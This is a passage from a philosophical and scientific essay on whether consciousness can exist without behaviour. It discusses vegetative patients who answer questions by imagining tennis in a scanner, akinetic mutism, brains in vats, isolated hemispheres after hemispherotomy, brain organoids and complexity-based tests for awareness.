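4. Therefore, being awake requires mental action.

On this view a dreamer has experiences but no longer guides them, which would explain why he is not surprised when a beach turns into his old school. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, similarly described falling asleep as a relaxing of the will in which a person gradually lets go of every interest.

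Strawson, who invented the Weather Watchers, rejects premise 3. In "Mental Ballistics" (2003) he argues that most thinking happens to us. We can set our minds to a problem and drag our attention back when it wanders, but we have to wait and see what comes. Someone counting backwards in sevens who has reached 93 asks herself what 93 minus 7 is, and 86 comes to mind without her choosing it. Thoughts also arrive in good order without anyone arranging them, as when people speak in grammatical sentences they have not planned word by word.

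Daydreaming seems to favour Strawson. In 2010 Matthew Killingsworth and Daniel Gilbert reported prompting 2,250 adults through a phone app at random moments of the day. In 47 per cent of the replies, people's minds were on something other than what they were doing. Some of this thinking may have been deliberate, as when someone plans dinner during a meeting, so the figure does not show that people were passive for nearly half the day. But many daydreams are undirected, and the daydreamer is awake throughout. O'Shaughnessy's defenders can answer that she could take charge of her thoughts at any moment. That is true, but it changes the claim to one that being awake requires the ability to guide one's thoughts, whether or not one is using it.

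Absorption is a less clear case of acting. A woman gripped by a film follows the plot, remembers who has the gun and ignores the people eating behind her, and she does none of it deliberately. Whether she is doing something or the film is doing something to her seems to depend partly on how we use the word "doing", though she can still look away.

Exhaustion weakens the ability to direct thought and attention. A man up for two nights with a sick child may be unable to hold a thought for more than a few seconds, yet he hears the rain and knows where he is. If he could no longer turn his attention to anything, even the child's crying, we would probably hesitate to call him awake. To that extent O'Shaughnessy may be right about waking, though his claim then looks more like an account of what we mean by "awake" than a discovery about what wakefulness depends on.

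Mental action also occurs in sleep, so it does not prove that a person is awake. In a 2021 study, Karen Konkoly and colleagues gave arithmetic problems, such as eight minus six, to lucid dreamers (people who know they are dreaming) during rapid eye movement sleep. The dreamers answered with eye movements. They were right in 18 per cent of 158 attempts and wrong in 3 per cent, and in most attempts they did not respond.

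None of this shows that experience depends on mental action. O'Shaughnessy's claim is about being awake, and he agrees that dreamers have experiences. Dreamers may not be wholly passive, since in their dreams they run away from things and try to catch trains, but a vivid dream can continue with very little control from the dreamer. An exhausted man can also feel a headache without directing his thoughts at all.

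### Imagining tennis in a scanner

Strawson's account allows for the mental actions that doctors try to detect. To imagine tennis for half a minute, a person has to start the images and restart them when they fade, and Strawson accepts that we can do this.

In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues used the task with a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months after a road accident. They scanned her with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, and asked her to imagine playing tennis or walking through the rooms of her house for 30 seconds at a time, with rests in between. Imagining tennis increased activity in the supplementary motor area, which helps to organise movements, and imagining her house increased it in areas that process places and routes. Her results were statistically indistinguishable from those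 of 12 healthy volunteers.

In 2010, Martin Monti, Owen and others extended this to 54 patients in Cambridge and Liège. Of these, 23 were in a vegetative state and 31 were minimally conscious, meaning they showed slight or inconsistent signs of awareness. Five of the 54 could change their brain activity on request, and four of those five had been diagnosed as vegetative. When the team tested the five again at the bedside, they found some sign of awareness in three and none in the other two.

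The team then tried to hold a conversation with one of them, a young man. They asked him yes-or-no questions, such as whether his father's name was Alexander, and told him to imagine tennis for one answer and the rooms of a house for the other. He answered five of the six questions correctly, and the scanner showed almost no activity for the sixth. Someone guessing would get all five right one time in 32. The healthy volunteers who tried the method answered all their questions correctly.

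Other patients have since answered in the same way. Mackenzie Graham, an ethicist, describes in Nautilus how Owen questioned Scott Routley, who had not responded to anyone in the 12 years since his injury. Routley knew his name, the year and that he was in a hospital. He also knew the name of a care worker he had met only after the injury, so he had kept learning while he seemed unaware. He answered that he was not in pain and that he liked watching hockey. Patients need about an hour to answer five questions this way and are then exhausted.

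### How many patients respond

Neurologists call the condition of patients like Routley cognitive motor dissociation. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of it so far, pooled data on 353 adults from six centres in several countries, collected from 2006 to 2023. Each patient had a standard bedside examination and, within a week, an fMRI or EEG test with instructions such as "imagine opening and closing your hand".

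| Result of the bedside examination | Patients | Responded on fMRI or EEG |
|---|---|---|
| Coma or vegetative state | 140 | 28 (20%) |
| Signs of awareness, such as following an object with the eyes, but no response to commands | 101 | 32 (32%) |
| Follows commands or speaks intelligibly | 112 | 43 (38%) |

Newspapers usually quote a figure of one in four, which combines the first two rows (60 of 241). For patients who seemed entirely unaware, it is one in five. Among patients who did not follow commands at the bedside, 36 per cent of those injured by accidents or violence responded, against 9 per cent of those whose hearts had stopped.

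Every patient in the third row could follow a command or speak in front of a doctor, yet the scanner or EEG missed 62 per cent of them. Some healthy volunteers fail too. Imagining something over and over for several minutes takes more memory, attention and persistence than squeezing a hand once, and the researchers had set their statistics to avoid false alarms, which makes it easier to miss a real response. If the tests miss the same share of patients who understand commands but cannot respond at the bedside, the 60 who responded to the tests would imply that about 156 of the 241 could follow commands. This is only an illustration, because it assumes that none of the 60 was a false alarm and that the two groups are alike. Even so, a family can conclude very little from a negative result.

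False alarms are also a concern. Among the patients who had both tests, fMRI and EEG agreed barely more often than they would by chance. Bodien and colleagues suggest that patients' alertness fluctuates from day to day, or that the two methods measure different things. Both explanations are plausible, but noise would produce the same pattern. The share of patients who responded also ranged from 2 per cent at one centre to 45 per cent at another, and the centres used different tasks, patients and analyses. In an earlier study, published in 2011, Damian Cruse and colleagues reported EEG responses in three of 16 vegetative patients. Another group reanalysed the data in 2013 and argued that the responses were not statistically significant under a more suitable test, though Cruse's group defended its findings.

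Some patients may be moving too slightly for anyone to see. In 2025 a team at Stony Brook University in New York filmed the faces of 37 patients with recent brain injuries and used software to track tiny movements of the skin. On average, the software detected eye opening in response to a command about four days before doctors did. Strictly, a patient whose response is detected this way does not have a dissociation between thought and movement. As with "complete" locked-in syndrome, the diagnosis depends on how closely the patient is examined.

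### Whether a response proves an intention

The argument that these patients are conscious has two steps. Following a command shows that the patient acted intentionally, and acting intentionally shows that the patient is conscious.

Nachev and Hacker dispute the first step. Healthy people who imagine tennis show a certain pattern of brain activity, but it does not follow that anyone who shows the pattern is imagining tennis. The supplementary motor area becomes active when people imagine any action at all, when they hold one back, and when they watch somebody else act. Some patients with damage to one side of the brain fail to notice an object on the opposite side when a second object competes with it, yet the unnoticed object still produces strong activity in the visual areas of their brains.

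They also say that the woman in the 2006 study showed no sign of choosing. If she had refused to imagine tennis, the scan would have looked the same as if she had been unable to. The scan also could not rule out that she was what they call an asymptotic perseverator, someone who can only repeat an activity she has been told to do until the next instruction comes. They compare such a patient to "a keyboard with sticky keys".

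An earlier version of the doubt was that the word "tennis" set off the activity automatically. Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2007), in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, replied that automatic responses to words last a few seconds and occur in areas that process words. The woman's activity lasted the full 30 seconds, until she heard the instruction to rest, and occurred in the areas people use for the imagery itself. They also scanned a healthy volunteer who heard sentences like "The man played tennis" without being told to imagine anything, and found no sustained activity. Although they tested only one volunteer this way, the reply is good evidence against the idea that the word alone was responsible. It does not rule out the perseverator, who would also carry on for 30 seconds.

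The young man who answered questions is a much harder case for the sceptics. The researchers cued each answer with the same word, whether the right answer was yes or no, so what he imagined depended on what he knew about his family rather than on the cue. Nachev and Hacker had asked for evidence that a patient could do one thing on one occasion and another on the next, and this looks like it. They reply that a simple computer program could answer six questions, so his six answers show only the limited abilities needed to give them. But nobody had programmed this man's brain with a code in which imagining tennis meant yes. He had to understand the code when the researchers explained it, remember it and apply it to his own past.

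Their more general objection is that nobody can check the test. We find out how often a medical test gives false alarms by trying it on people whose condition we know by other means, and we have no other means for a patient who shows no behaviour. The objection is too pessimistic. Renewed bedside examination, which found signs of awareness in three of Monti's five patients, was an independent but imperfect check. Patients who recover could provide another by saying whether they had been imagining tennis, though many would have forgotten.

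Responding on a scan also predicts recovery. In a 2025 Columbia University study, roughly three-quarters of patients with both cognitive motor dissociation and normal-looking bursts of sleep activity showed signs of consciousness by the time they left hospital, compared with fewer than a third of those with neither. Nachev and Hacker had allowed for this, since a sign that a patient will recover, such as a returning reflex, need not be a sign that she is conscious now.

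They are right that the 2006 scan did not put the matter "beyond any doubt", as the researchers had said it did. They are also right that "conscious or not" is too crude a question, and that researchers should work out which abilities each patient has and to what degree. Their view that no scan of this kind can be evidence of mental activity is much less convincing. It rests on the idea, which Hacker takes from Wittgenstein, that we can apply words like "thinks" only to what shows in behaviour or in something that serves as a code for it. Few people who study these patients would accept that idea.

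### Akinetic mutism

A rare condition called akinetic mutism raises the question of whether someone could follow commands without having intentions of their own. Patients can move and speak but hardly ever do, usually because of damage to the inner surfaces of the frontal lobes or the pathways connected with them. Azevedo and Andrade describe a typical case in which a man feels hungry and can feed himself, but will not ask for food if nobody brings it. He follows a command slowly and incompletely, and only after hearing it several times. Doctors have seen patients say nothing to a visitor in the room and then answer a telephone call.

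Locked-in syndrome is almost the reverse of akinetic mutism, in which patients have working limbs but seem to want almost nothing. One patient with akinetic mutism, asked about his private thoughts, said "I think of nothing" and "I don't want anything". Bauby, who had locked-in syndrome, wanted many things but could move only one eyelid.

In *Consciousness, Intention, and Command-Following in the Vegetative State*, Klein (2017) argues that the patients who respond in scanners have a deficit like that of severe akinetic mutism, which he understands as an inability to form and maintain intentions. The damage is in much the same parts of the brain in both conditions. Someone with akinetic mutism can follow an instruction, and may even read a text and answer questions about it, if others keep prompting him. The woman who imagined tennis might likewise have done so only because a voice told her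 to, and might have done nothing between scans.

Klein still thinks these patients are probably conscious, but for a different reason. People with milder akinetic mutism can describe an empty state of mind, and some who recover remember what went on around them. In 1983 Antonio Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen described a woman who had lain almost silent after a stroke. When she got better, she said she had been able to follow conversations but had nothing to say, and that her mind had been empty. On Klein's account, such patients are aware of their surroundings as people are dimly aware of things at the edge of their attention, but nothing is at the center of it.

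Davies and Levy (2016), in *Persistent Vegetative State, Akinetic Mutism, and Consciousness*, took up Klein's comparison. Azevedo and Andrade read them as defending the two-step argument for consciousness, but Levy's own account of their joint work, in a blog post called *Consciousness in the persistent vegetative state*, is more sceptical than Klein's. Levy offers three reasons for doubt:

- When a patient with mild akinetic mutism says that his mind is empty, the question may have drawn the answer out of him in the same way as a command draws out a movement.
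- Only some of those who recover remember being aware, and what is true of them may not be true of the rest, still less of vegetative patients.
- A person may later recall information that his brain took in without his being conscious of it at the time.

The last of these resembles Dennett's suggestion about dreams and has the same weakness, since it would count against almost any memory. The second is the strongest, because Klein has to generalize from people who recovered from akinetic mutism to people who never show any sign of awareness, based on similar brain damage and similar responses to prompting.

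Levy also denies that the responses are a sign of agency. One objection is that a prompt lets the patient use an ability he has all along. Levy replies that agents can act fairly independently of their surroundings and vary what they do, whereas a plant's responses are fixed. But a man who reads a page and then answers questions about it differs from a plant, because his answers depend on what the page says. He seems to lack any goal that did not come from somebody else, so he has only part of what agency requires. We cannot tell from a single command whether the woman in the scanner was like him or spent her days longing for someone to ask her another question.

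A commenter on Levy's post pointed out that Klein's argument should also apply to bedside examinations, since doctors ask patients to follow commands there too. Levy accepts this, and thinks some of the responses that lead doctors to diagnose minimal consciousness may be habits that don't require consciousness. Klein's argument therefore gives no more reason to distrust the scanner than to distrust bedside examinations.

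### Agency as evidence of experience

Tim Bayne, one of the philosophers behind the idea of islands of awareness, is the best-known defender of the second step, from acting intentionally to being conscious. In *How to Evaluate the Unity Thesis*, a chapter of his 2010 book on the unity of consciousness, he argues that the test for consciousness should be intentional action. Most researchers rely on a person's report, which he counts as only one kind of intentional action. His example is an experiment in which monkeys saw a different picture with each eye. People in this position see first one picture and then the other, and the monkeys, which had learned to press a bar for each picture, switched in much the same way. Bayne doubts that the monkeys were reporting anything, since a report is meant to give somebody a belief. He takes the bar presses as good evidence of what the monkeys saw because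 the presses were intentional.

Bayne claims only that intentional action is enough to justify ascribing consciousness. He draws no conclusion from its absence, so locked-in syndrome, in which a conscious person cannot move, is not the counterexample that Azevedo and Andrade take it to be. People with the syndrome also still act in thought.

The serious counterexamples are actions without experience. D.F., a woman who lost much of her vision for shape through carbon monoxide poisoning, could post a card through a slot although she could not say which way the slot was turned. Bayne answers that people can do very little with such skills alone. D.F. would pick up a screwdriver by the wrong end because she could not see that it was a screwdriver. When she posted the card, she consciously set the goal, and an unconscious system worked out the angle of her hand. Sleepwalking and some epileptic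 seizures are harder for him to explain, because people can do complicated things during them and remember little or nothing. But what they do is mostly routine, and forgetting does not prove that they had no experience.

The anarchic hand is harder still, because here the goal itself seems to be missing from consciousness. After certain brain injuries, one of a patient's hands may reach for door handles or lift a cup of tea that she knows is too hot, while the other hand tries to stop it. Bayne (2024), in *Against Unconscious Volition*, argues that these movements have a goal but are not the patient's doing:

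1. A volition, the mental event that starts and guides an action, belongs to the person as a whole and not merely to some part of her brain.
2. Whatever belongs to the person as a whole must be able to play a part in coordinating her beliefs, intentions and actions.
3. Only conscious states can play that part directly.
4. Therefore, there are no unconscious volitions.

This could become circular if every purposeful movement without experience turned out not to count as the agent's own. Bayne avoids that by defining what belongs to the person in terms of coordination, without mentioning consciousness. His test is whether relevant news would stop the movement. Someone who can't resist a doughnut will still keep his hands in his pockets if he hears that it is poisoned, but as far as Bayne knows, no such news would stop an anarchic hand.

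Premise 3 is open to question. It generalises from people, such as those with blindsight, whose unconscious information does not enter their reasoning without help. These cases give good reason to expect the same of other people, but weaker reason to expect it of a severely injured brain, which may have lost some connections and kept others. Jakob Hohwy raises the related worry that scientists who identify conscious patients by their voluntary control will end up studying the brain's basis for voluntary control, which may not be its basis for experience.

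Levy, despite his doubts about the scans, also keeps agency as a marker of consciousness, provided that it is flexible. He thinks consciousness makes information available to many brain systems at once, which allows people to respond in new ways. Flexibility seems the right condition, and Bayne's doughnut test is one way to apply it. By that standard, imagining tennis on command is modest evidence of experience, because a single well-learned routine might produce it. Answering questions is considerably stronger evidence, because the patient has to adapt what he does to what he knows. The German patient's requests for socks and beer leave hardly any doubt that he was conscious.

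Failing to follow a command is poor evidence of unconsciousness, since brain scans failed to detect this ability in most of the patients who could follow a command at the bedside. A patient with akinetic mutism might fail only because she does not keep following the instruction. A test that requires no action would suit her better. Lorina Naci and Owen found that when healthy people watched a short Alfred Hitchcock film, their brain activity rose and fell together as the plot developed. Naci then showed the film to Jeff Tremblay, whom doctors had believed to be vegetative for more than ten years, and his brain activity followed the same course. This may show only that his brain was following the story, but following a story requires connecting current events with earlier ones, which people don't normally do without being aware of it. The method works only for patients who can see or hear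 the film.

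## A living brain with no input and no output

Showing a patient a film does not help if she can neither see nor hear it. A few people lose almost all sensation and movement at once, and some of them have recovered and described the experience.

Guillain–Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the peripheral nerves, can cut off a living brain's input and output. In the severest cases, paralysis spreads within days to the face, eyes and breathing muscles, and many sensory nerves fail too. Patients are clearly conscious at first and communicate through whatever movement they have left, until they lose that too. Bayne and colleagues report that even the reflexes doctors use to test the brainstem can disappear, so the patient appears brain-dead. Yet MRI scans show no change in the brain, and the few EEG recordings from this stage look like those of someone awake, or slightly slower.

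In 2017 Androu Abdalmalak and colleagues used near-infrared light to measure brain activity in a man with the syndrome. They asked him to confirm his surname, and asked whether he was in pain and whether he felt safe. They told him to imagine a movement if the answer was yes. He had just regained a little eye movement, and the answers he gave with his eyes matched those from his brain activity.

Most survivors remember this stage poorly, and many are confused as they recover. Some, however, recall being vividly conscious, in an altered state, while completely paralysed. In 2005 Valérie Cochen and colleagues compared 139 patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome with 55 other intensive care patients. Vivid dreams, hallucinations, delusions or similar disturbances affected 31 per cent of those with the syndrome and 16 per cent of the others, so the strain of intensive care probably does not explain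 them all.

These patients do not show that a completely isolated brain can be conscious. The man who answered questions could hear them, and the patients whose EEG responded to sounds could hear those sounds, so the best evidence that they were aware is also evidence that they were still receiving input. A survivor's hallucination might have happened in the days before the paralysis was complete, or during recovery.

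Benjamin Rohaut and colleagues described a more isolated patient in 2017. A stroke in the pons had left him completely paralysed and cut off sight, hearing and touch. Nobody could question him, so the researchers analysed his resting EEG. It resembled that of conscious patients, which suggested that he was conscious before he could show it himself, and his later progress confirmed this. He may still have had smell, taste and some signals from his organs, but his is the closest known case to a conscious human brain with no input or output.

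### The brain in a vat

The brain in a vat, which a computer feeds with its usual signals, is a purer case. Philosophers usually tell this story to raise a doubt about knowledge. If the brain could not tell the difference, how does anyone know that he is not such a brain? But the story can also support a claim about what experience depends on:

1. A brain in a vat could go through exactly the same activity as a brain in a body.
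2. Brains that go through the same activity have the same experiences.
3. The two brains differ in everything outside them.
4. Therefore, nothing outside the brain is part of the basis of experience.

Block accepts the conclusion, though he agrees that the body and the world cause our experiences. Within the brain, he distinguishes the core activity that makes an experience one of red rather than green from the wider activity that makes a person conscious at all. He also imagines a brain formed by chance from stray particles, and thinks it would have the corresponding experience if it were in the right state.

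Premise 2 comes close to assuming what the argument is meant to prove, since anyone who thinks the body is part of the basis will reject it. The story therefore illustrates Block's view more than it supports it. Thompson and Cosmelli question premise 1. They argue that to keep a brain working normally outside a body, engineers would have to build another body.

### Building the vat

Cosmelli and Thompson (2010), in *Embodiment or Envatment?*, give the fuller version of the argument. It adds requirements one at a time:

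1. The brain needs a protective case filled with fluid, which keeps it afloat and carries away the waste that neurons produce. Something has to keep renewing the fluid.
2. It needs blood or a substitute. A steady supply to the whole brain is not enough, because a region needs more when its neurons are busy. Functional MRI relies on this local matching of blood flow to activity.
3. It needs a pump, oxygen, and some way of keeping sugar, salts and water within narrow limits. In the body, the brain helps to do this. When it needs more glucose, for example, it prompts the adrenal glands to release cortisol and adrenaline, which raise the level in the blood.
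4. The brain generates most of its activity itself, so nobody outside can set the supply in advance. The vat must respond to the brain from moment to moment, and the brain must regulate the vat.
5. To have normal perceptions, the brain needs signals in every fibre of the optic nerve that change correctly whenever it commands the eyes to move. No computer could store the right response to every possible movement, so the practical solution is to give the brain real sensors and limbs.

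By this stage the vat takes in energy, regulates itself and moves about under the brain's control. Thompson and Cosmelli call it a surrogate body. Their default hypothesis, which they do not claim to have proved, is that consciousness needs a body or a surrogate for one.

The last requirement matters only if the aim is to reproduce ordinary perception. A brain that only has to be conscious, with no input and no output, needs no sensors or limbs. It still needs life support, but the case that the brain itself must control the vat is weaker than it looks. The arteries inside the brain widen and narrow to match local activity, and Thompson and Cosmelli let the engineers keep them. The rest of the supply can be cruder. In heart surgery a technician sets the flow of the heart–lung machine, and in intensive care nurses adjust a patient's glucose with insulin and sugar. Some of the patients described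 earlier are awake while machines and staff do much of this work. But each of them still has most of a body, so their cases do not show how little regulation a brain alone would need.

### Whether the support is part of the basis

Even if a brain could stay conscious only in a vat that resembled a body, the vat might still be just a cause of experience and not part of what experience consists in. A rainforest orchid may survive only in a greenhouse that closely imitates the forest's heat, damp and shade, but the greenhouse is not part of the orchid.

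Cosmelli and Thompson reply that nobody knows how to draw this line in the biology of consciousness. Neurons and their surroundings affect each other so closely that any change in one soon changes the other. If an engineer switched the brain's consciousness off and on, the chemistry of the vat would change each time. They conclude that the brain and the vat together, not the brain alone, suffice for consciousness, though they find it "difficult to say" whether its core is purely neural.

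If the blood's chemistry and the neurons' signalling always changed together, we would have no reason to pick one of them as the basis of consciousness, or to include both. But it may be possible to separate them roughly, by using a heart–lung machine to hold the blood's chemistry nearly constant while an anaesthetic alters the neurons' signalling. If consciousness then disappeared, that would be some evidence that the signalling was what mattered, although the chemistry immediately around the neurons would still have changed.

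Clark (2009) argues in *Spreading the Joy?* that the vat does not help Block's side either. Suppose a brain has lost the area that processes visual motion, and circuits in the vat take over that area's function, so the person sees things move. We would not conclude that the area had never been part of the basis of seeing motion. If the vat takes over more and more of the brain, eventually only a single neuron is left and a machine does everything else, and nobody would say that the person's experience depends on that neuron alone. So if the vat does everything a body does, the fact that the brain still has experiences there cannot show that the body was inessential, and if the vat does less, the comparison is unfair.

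Clark also objects to Noë treating whatever drives a process as part of it. A television transmitter controls the picture from moment to moment, but it isn't part of the set. Clark thinks this leaves the two sides at a stalemate that facts about timing may break. Experience may require groups of neurons to fire in step to within a few thousandths of a second. Muscles and limbs have mass, so the body is too slow to take part and passes on only slower changes. The body could then influence experience without being part of its basis.

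Thompson and Cosmelli reply that light reaches the first stages of vision faster than the brain builds up its response, and that the timing shows at most that fast brain activity is necessary for consciousness. They also say that Clark explains only the passing contents of perception, whereas being conscious at all is a state that changes slowly. This seems their best reply, because hormones and blood chemistry also change slowly. But it doesn't show that hormones and blood chemistry are part of the basis of consciousness, and Clark claims only that this basis is probably in the head.

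In their reply to Block's example of a brain formed by chance, Thompson and Cosmelli say that a disembodied brain no more has experiences than a disembodied stomach digests. But digestion can mean either breaking down food or nourishing an animal. Nourishment requires an animal, but food can break down outside a stomach, as the Italian biologist Lazzaro Spallanzani showed in the eighteenth century by dissolving meat in tubes of gastric juice. The comparison should therefore persuade only someone who already thinks that experience is more like nourishing an animal than like dissolving meat.

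In Dennett's story "Where Am I?" (1978), surgeons put his brain in a vat in Houston and link it by radio to his body, which looks at the brain through the glass. He knows that his brain is in the vat, but he can't make himself feel that he is in there too. Because the brain still has input and output, the story is mainly about where a person is. Later, when the body is working underground in Oklahoma, the links fail one after another, and Dennett finds himself in Houston, without a body and still thinking. He can stipulate this in a story, but whether a real brain would go on having experiences without these links is an empirical question.

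### Perfused brains

Bayne and colleagues call a conscious system an island of awareness only if it has no remaining connections that could carry signals in or out. This excludes dreamers and people with Guillain–Barré syndrome, because their brains can regain their connections. It also excludes patients who imagine tennis on request, because they hear the request. The three candidates are a whole brain outside the skull, a hemisphere that surgeons have disconnected from the rest of the brain, and a cerebral organoid.

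In 2019 Zvonimir Vrselja, Nenad Sestan and colleagues at Yale University reported an experiment on the brains of pigs slaughtered for meat. Up to four hours after death, they connected each brain to a system called BrainEx, which pumped an oxygen-carrying solution through its blood vessels for several hours. Circulation returned in the small vessels, cells resumed metabolism, and some connections between neurons were spontaneously active. But the EEG showed no brain-wide activity.

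The solution contained a drug that suppresses neural activity. The flat EEG is therefore good evidence that these brains were unconscious, but we can infer little from it about what a perfused brain could do without the drug. The researchers were ready to use anaesthetics and cooling if organised activity appeared.

Older experiments did not block neurons from signaling. In 1963 the American neurosurgeon Robert White isolated the brains of monkeys, kept them supplied with blood and recorded EEG activity. Thirty years later Michel Mühlethaler and colleagues kept guinea pig brains alive at low temperature in a dish, and signals passed through chains of several neurons. Neither result shows that the brains had experiences, because parts of the brain are also active in dreamless sleep. But they suggest that the flat EEG in the pig experiment was not an inevitable result of removing a brain from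 its body.

### A hemisphere cut off inside the head

Surgeons sometimes disconnect half of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy that drugs cannot control. In a hemispherotomy, they cut the diseased hemisphere's links to the other hemisphere, the thalamus and the brainstem, but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The child remains conscious and often recovers well. Some signals may still reach the disconnected hemisphere, for example from the nose, but nothing that happens in it can show in the child's behaviour. The operation goes further than split-brain surgery, which separates the hemispheres from each other but leaves each connected to the body.

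The first evidence about these hemispheres came from resting brain scans of two young patients, reported by Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020) in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*. Less blood flowed through the isolated hemisphere, but its regions still worked together in the usual networks. A computer program trained to classify patients matched the hemisphere's activity most closely to that of people in a minimally conscious state.

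Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, compared 26 people who had had the operation with 24 healthy people. They looked for the default-mode network, a set of regions that become more active when people daydream, remember or think about themselves. Only eight patients had enough healthy tissue on the cut-off side for the analysis. In those eight, activity in the network's regions still rose and fell together as it does in healthy people. The usual opposition between this network's activity and that of other regions was weaker. People also lose this opposition under some anaesthetics.

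Bauer and colleagues regard the network as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. It also persists to some degree in deep sleep, under anaesthesia and in coma, so its presence does little to rule out unconsciousness. The scans do show that the hemisphere does not fall silent or lapse into random activity, which researchers had thought possible.

Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, measured electrical activity, which is a better indicator of whether a brain is awake. They used EEG recordings of ten awake children, made in the year before surgery and again between seven months and three years after it. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large area at the back of one hemisphere in the other three. The researchers discarded stretches with epileptic activity and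 compared each isolated area with the matching area on the other side. They also used recordings from 44 healthy children, awake and asleep.

The two most important measurements were the strength of very slow waves and the spectral exponent. Very slow waves, below two cycles a second, are typical of deep sleep. The spectral exponent describes how steeply the signal's strength falls as its frequency rises. The fall is steeper in deep sleep and under many anaesthetics than in wakefulness, but it stays close to waking values in people who dream under ketamine.

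After the operation, the fall became steeper on the isolated side in all ten children. On average it lay between the values for the two deeper stages of ordinary non-REM sleep, while the other side still resembled wakefulness. The slow waves were also stronger on the isolated side, but they were weaker and longer than those of natural sleep. The isolated side had no sleep spindles, which are short bursts that depend on the thalamus.

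The finding is good evidence against ordinary waking experience in the isolated hemisphere. It is weaker evidence against dreamlike experience, because people woken from deep sleep sometimes report dreams. Slow waves can also dominate the EEG of conscious people with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, and scalp electrodes can miss a small area that behaves differently from its surroundings. *Hemispherotomy*, the preprint of the study, presented the results as a challenge to the idea of islands of awareness after the operation. In the published paper, Colombo and colleagues conclude more cautiously that awareness is probably absent or reduced.

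The study also suggests that the isolated hemisphere produces slow waves because it has lost its links to the thalamus and brainstem, which help to keep the cortex awake. The healthy hemisphere keeps those links, and its waves did not slow significantly, even though the operation disconnected it from its partner too. Animal experiments support this explanation, since slabs of cortex cut off from the rest of the brain also produce slow waves. Scientific American's *Can a severed brain remain conscious?* reports that Marcello Massimini, who led the study, calls this the "default state" of disconnected cortex.

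A whole brain in a vat would keep its thalamus and brainstem, so the children's recordings do not show that it would enter the same state. In the 1930s the Belgian physiologist Frédéric Bremer cut through the nervous systems of cats at two levels. Cats cut just below the brainstem still alternated between waking and sleeping patterns. When he cut higher up, through the midbrain, the EEG looked like continuous sleep, although later researchers found that some cats kept alive for longer recovered waking patterns. Losing the connection to the spinal cord and most of the body therefore disrupts wakefulness less than losing the connection to the lower brainstem. But the cats cut at the lower level could still see and hear, so their brains were not fully isolated.

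It is also unclear whether the brainstem and thalamus only cause the cortex to be conscious or are part of what makes up consciousness. Bayne and colleagues suggest that electrical or chemical stimulation might one day replace the input from these regions to the cortex. If the isolated cortex then became as active as waking cortex, that would support the claim that the brainstem is only a cause. It would still be difficult to find out whether anyone was having an experience.

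### Brain organoids

A cerebral organoid has never been part of a person's body. Researchers guide stem cells to become brain tissue, which then organises itself. *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* compares this with heart organoids, which begin to beat on their own. Brain cells likewise begin to signal to one another.

*Advances and applications of brain organoids in central nervous system disorders* describes organoids that survived for more than nine months and grew cells that responded to light. Others, after six months, produced electrical activity resembling that of fetuses in mid or late pregnancy. This resemblance doesn't show that organoids have experiences, because similar waves can come from quite different tissue and nobody knows whether fetuses at that stage have experiences. Organoids are also tiny, and most have no blood vessels and only some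 of the brain's parts. According to *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications*, many researchers don't expect organoids to become conscious in the near future, although several theories imply that some already could be.

Croxford and Bayne (2024) argue in *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness* that organoids without a body are not plausible candidates for consciousness. They think any adequate theory should accept that consciousness depends in some way on having a body, and that it depends on representation, meaning that something in the brain stands for something else. In an ordinary animal, activity in the visual cortex can stand for an edge or a face because of its connections with the eyes and with behaviour. It is hard to see what activity in an organoid could stand for if it has never had such connections.

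This is compatible with Bayne's work on islands of awareness. A brain removed from an adult, or a child's isolated hemisphere, may meet conditions that an organoid does not, because its activity came to represent things before it was isolated.

The embodiment condition is easier to doubt than the representation condition. All the creatures we know to be conscious have bodies, but they also have evolutionary histories and a certain size, and we can't tell from them alone which of these features matter. The representation condition has more support, because ordinary experiences present something, if only a colour or an ache. A defender of organoid consciousness could reply that some activity in the organoid might represent other activity within it, or that a very simple experience might represent nothing.

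Some organoids do have input and output. In 2022 Sergiu Pașca's group at Stanford University reported transplanting human organoids into the brains of newborn rats. Touching the rats' whiskers made the human cells respond, and the researchers trained the rats to seek water when those cells were stimulated. The transplanted tissue is part of a living body and is no longer isolated. If it contributes to any experience, the experience is presumably the rat's.

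### Looking for experience without behaviour

Since an island of awareness can never give a report, a test has to examine its activity directly. Bayne and colleagues recommend the perturbational complexity index, which Massimini's group developed. The procedure is roughly this:

1. A magnetic coil held against the scalp delivers a pulse that makes a patch of cortex fire.
2. EEG electrodes record how the activity spreads during the next few hundred milliseconds.
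3. A computer turns the recording into a grid of ones and zeros, which shows where and when there was a significant response.
4. A program compresses the grid, as one compresses a computer file. The less the grid can shrink, the higher the index, which runs from 0 to 1.

A grid compresses less when many areas respond, each in its own way, than when the response stays in one place or spreads everywhere in the same form. The index is therefore high only when the parts of the cortex influence one another and also differ from one another, as theorists expect of a conscious brain.

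In Sarasso's experiment with three anaesthetics, the index was low in the volunteers given propofol or xenon and high in those who dreamed under ketamine. In 2016 Silvia Casarotto and colleagues studied 150 people who could say, at the time or afterwards, whether they had been conscious. A threshold of 0.31 sorted all of them correctly. They then tested 43 patients in a vegetative state, and nine scored above the threshold.

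The test requires no hearing, understanding or effort, so it avoids the main weakness of asking patients to imagine playing tennis. But the pulse might trigger a seizure in an isolated hemisphere prone to epilepsy. Researchers can instead measure how varied the EEG is without stimulating the brain, which is safer but tells them less about how the brain's parts affect one another.

Cecconi, Laureys and Annen, in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, doubt that the index can be used for islands. They object that it reduces consciousness to a single number, although experience has other features, such as belonging to someone's point of view, and that unconscious networks might be complex too. They also object that a threshold calibrated on people may mean nothing elsewhere, just as a resting temperature of 40°C is a sign of illness in a woman but normal in a bird. Slices of cortex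 in a dish have scored 0.2 on a version of the index, which would count as unconscious in a person. Nobody can say whether that score means the same in a slice, because calibrating the scale would require reports that slices cannot give.

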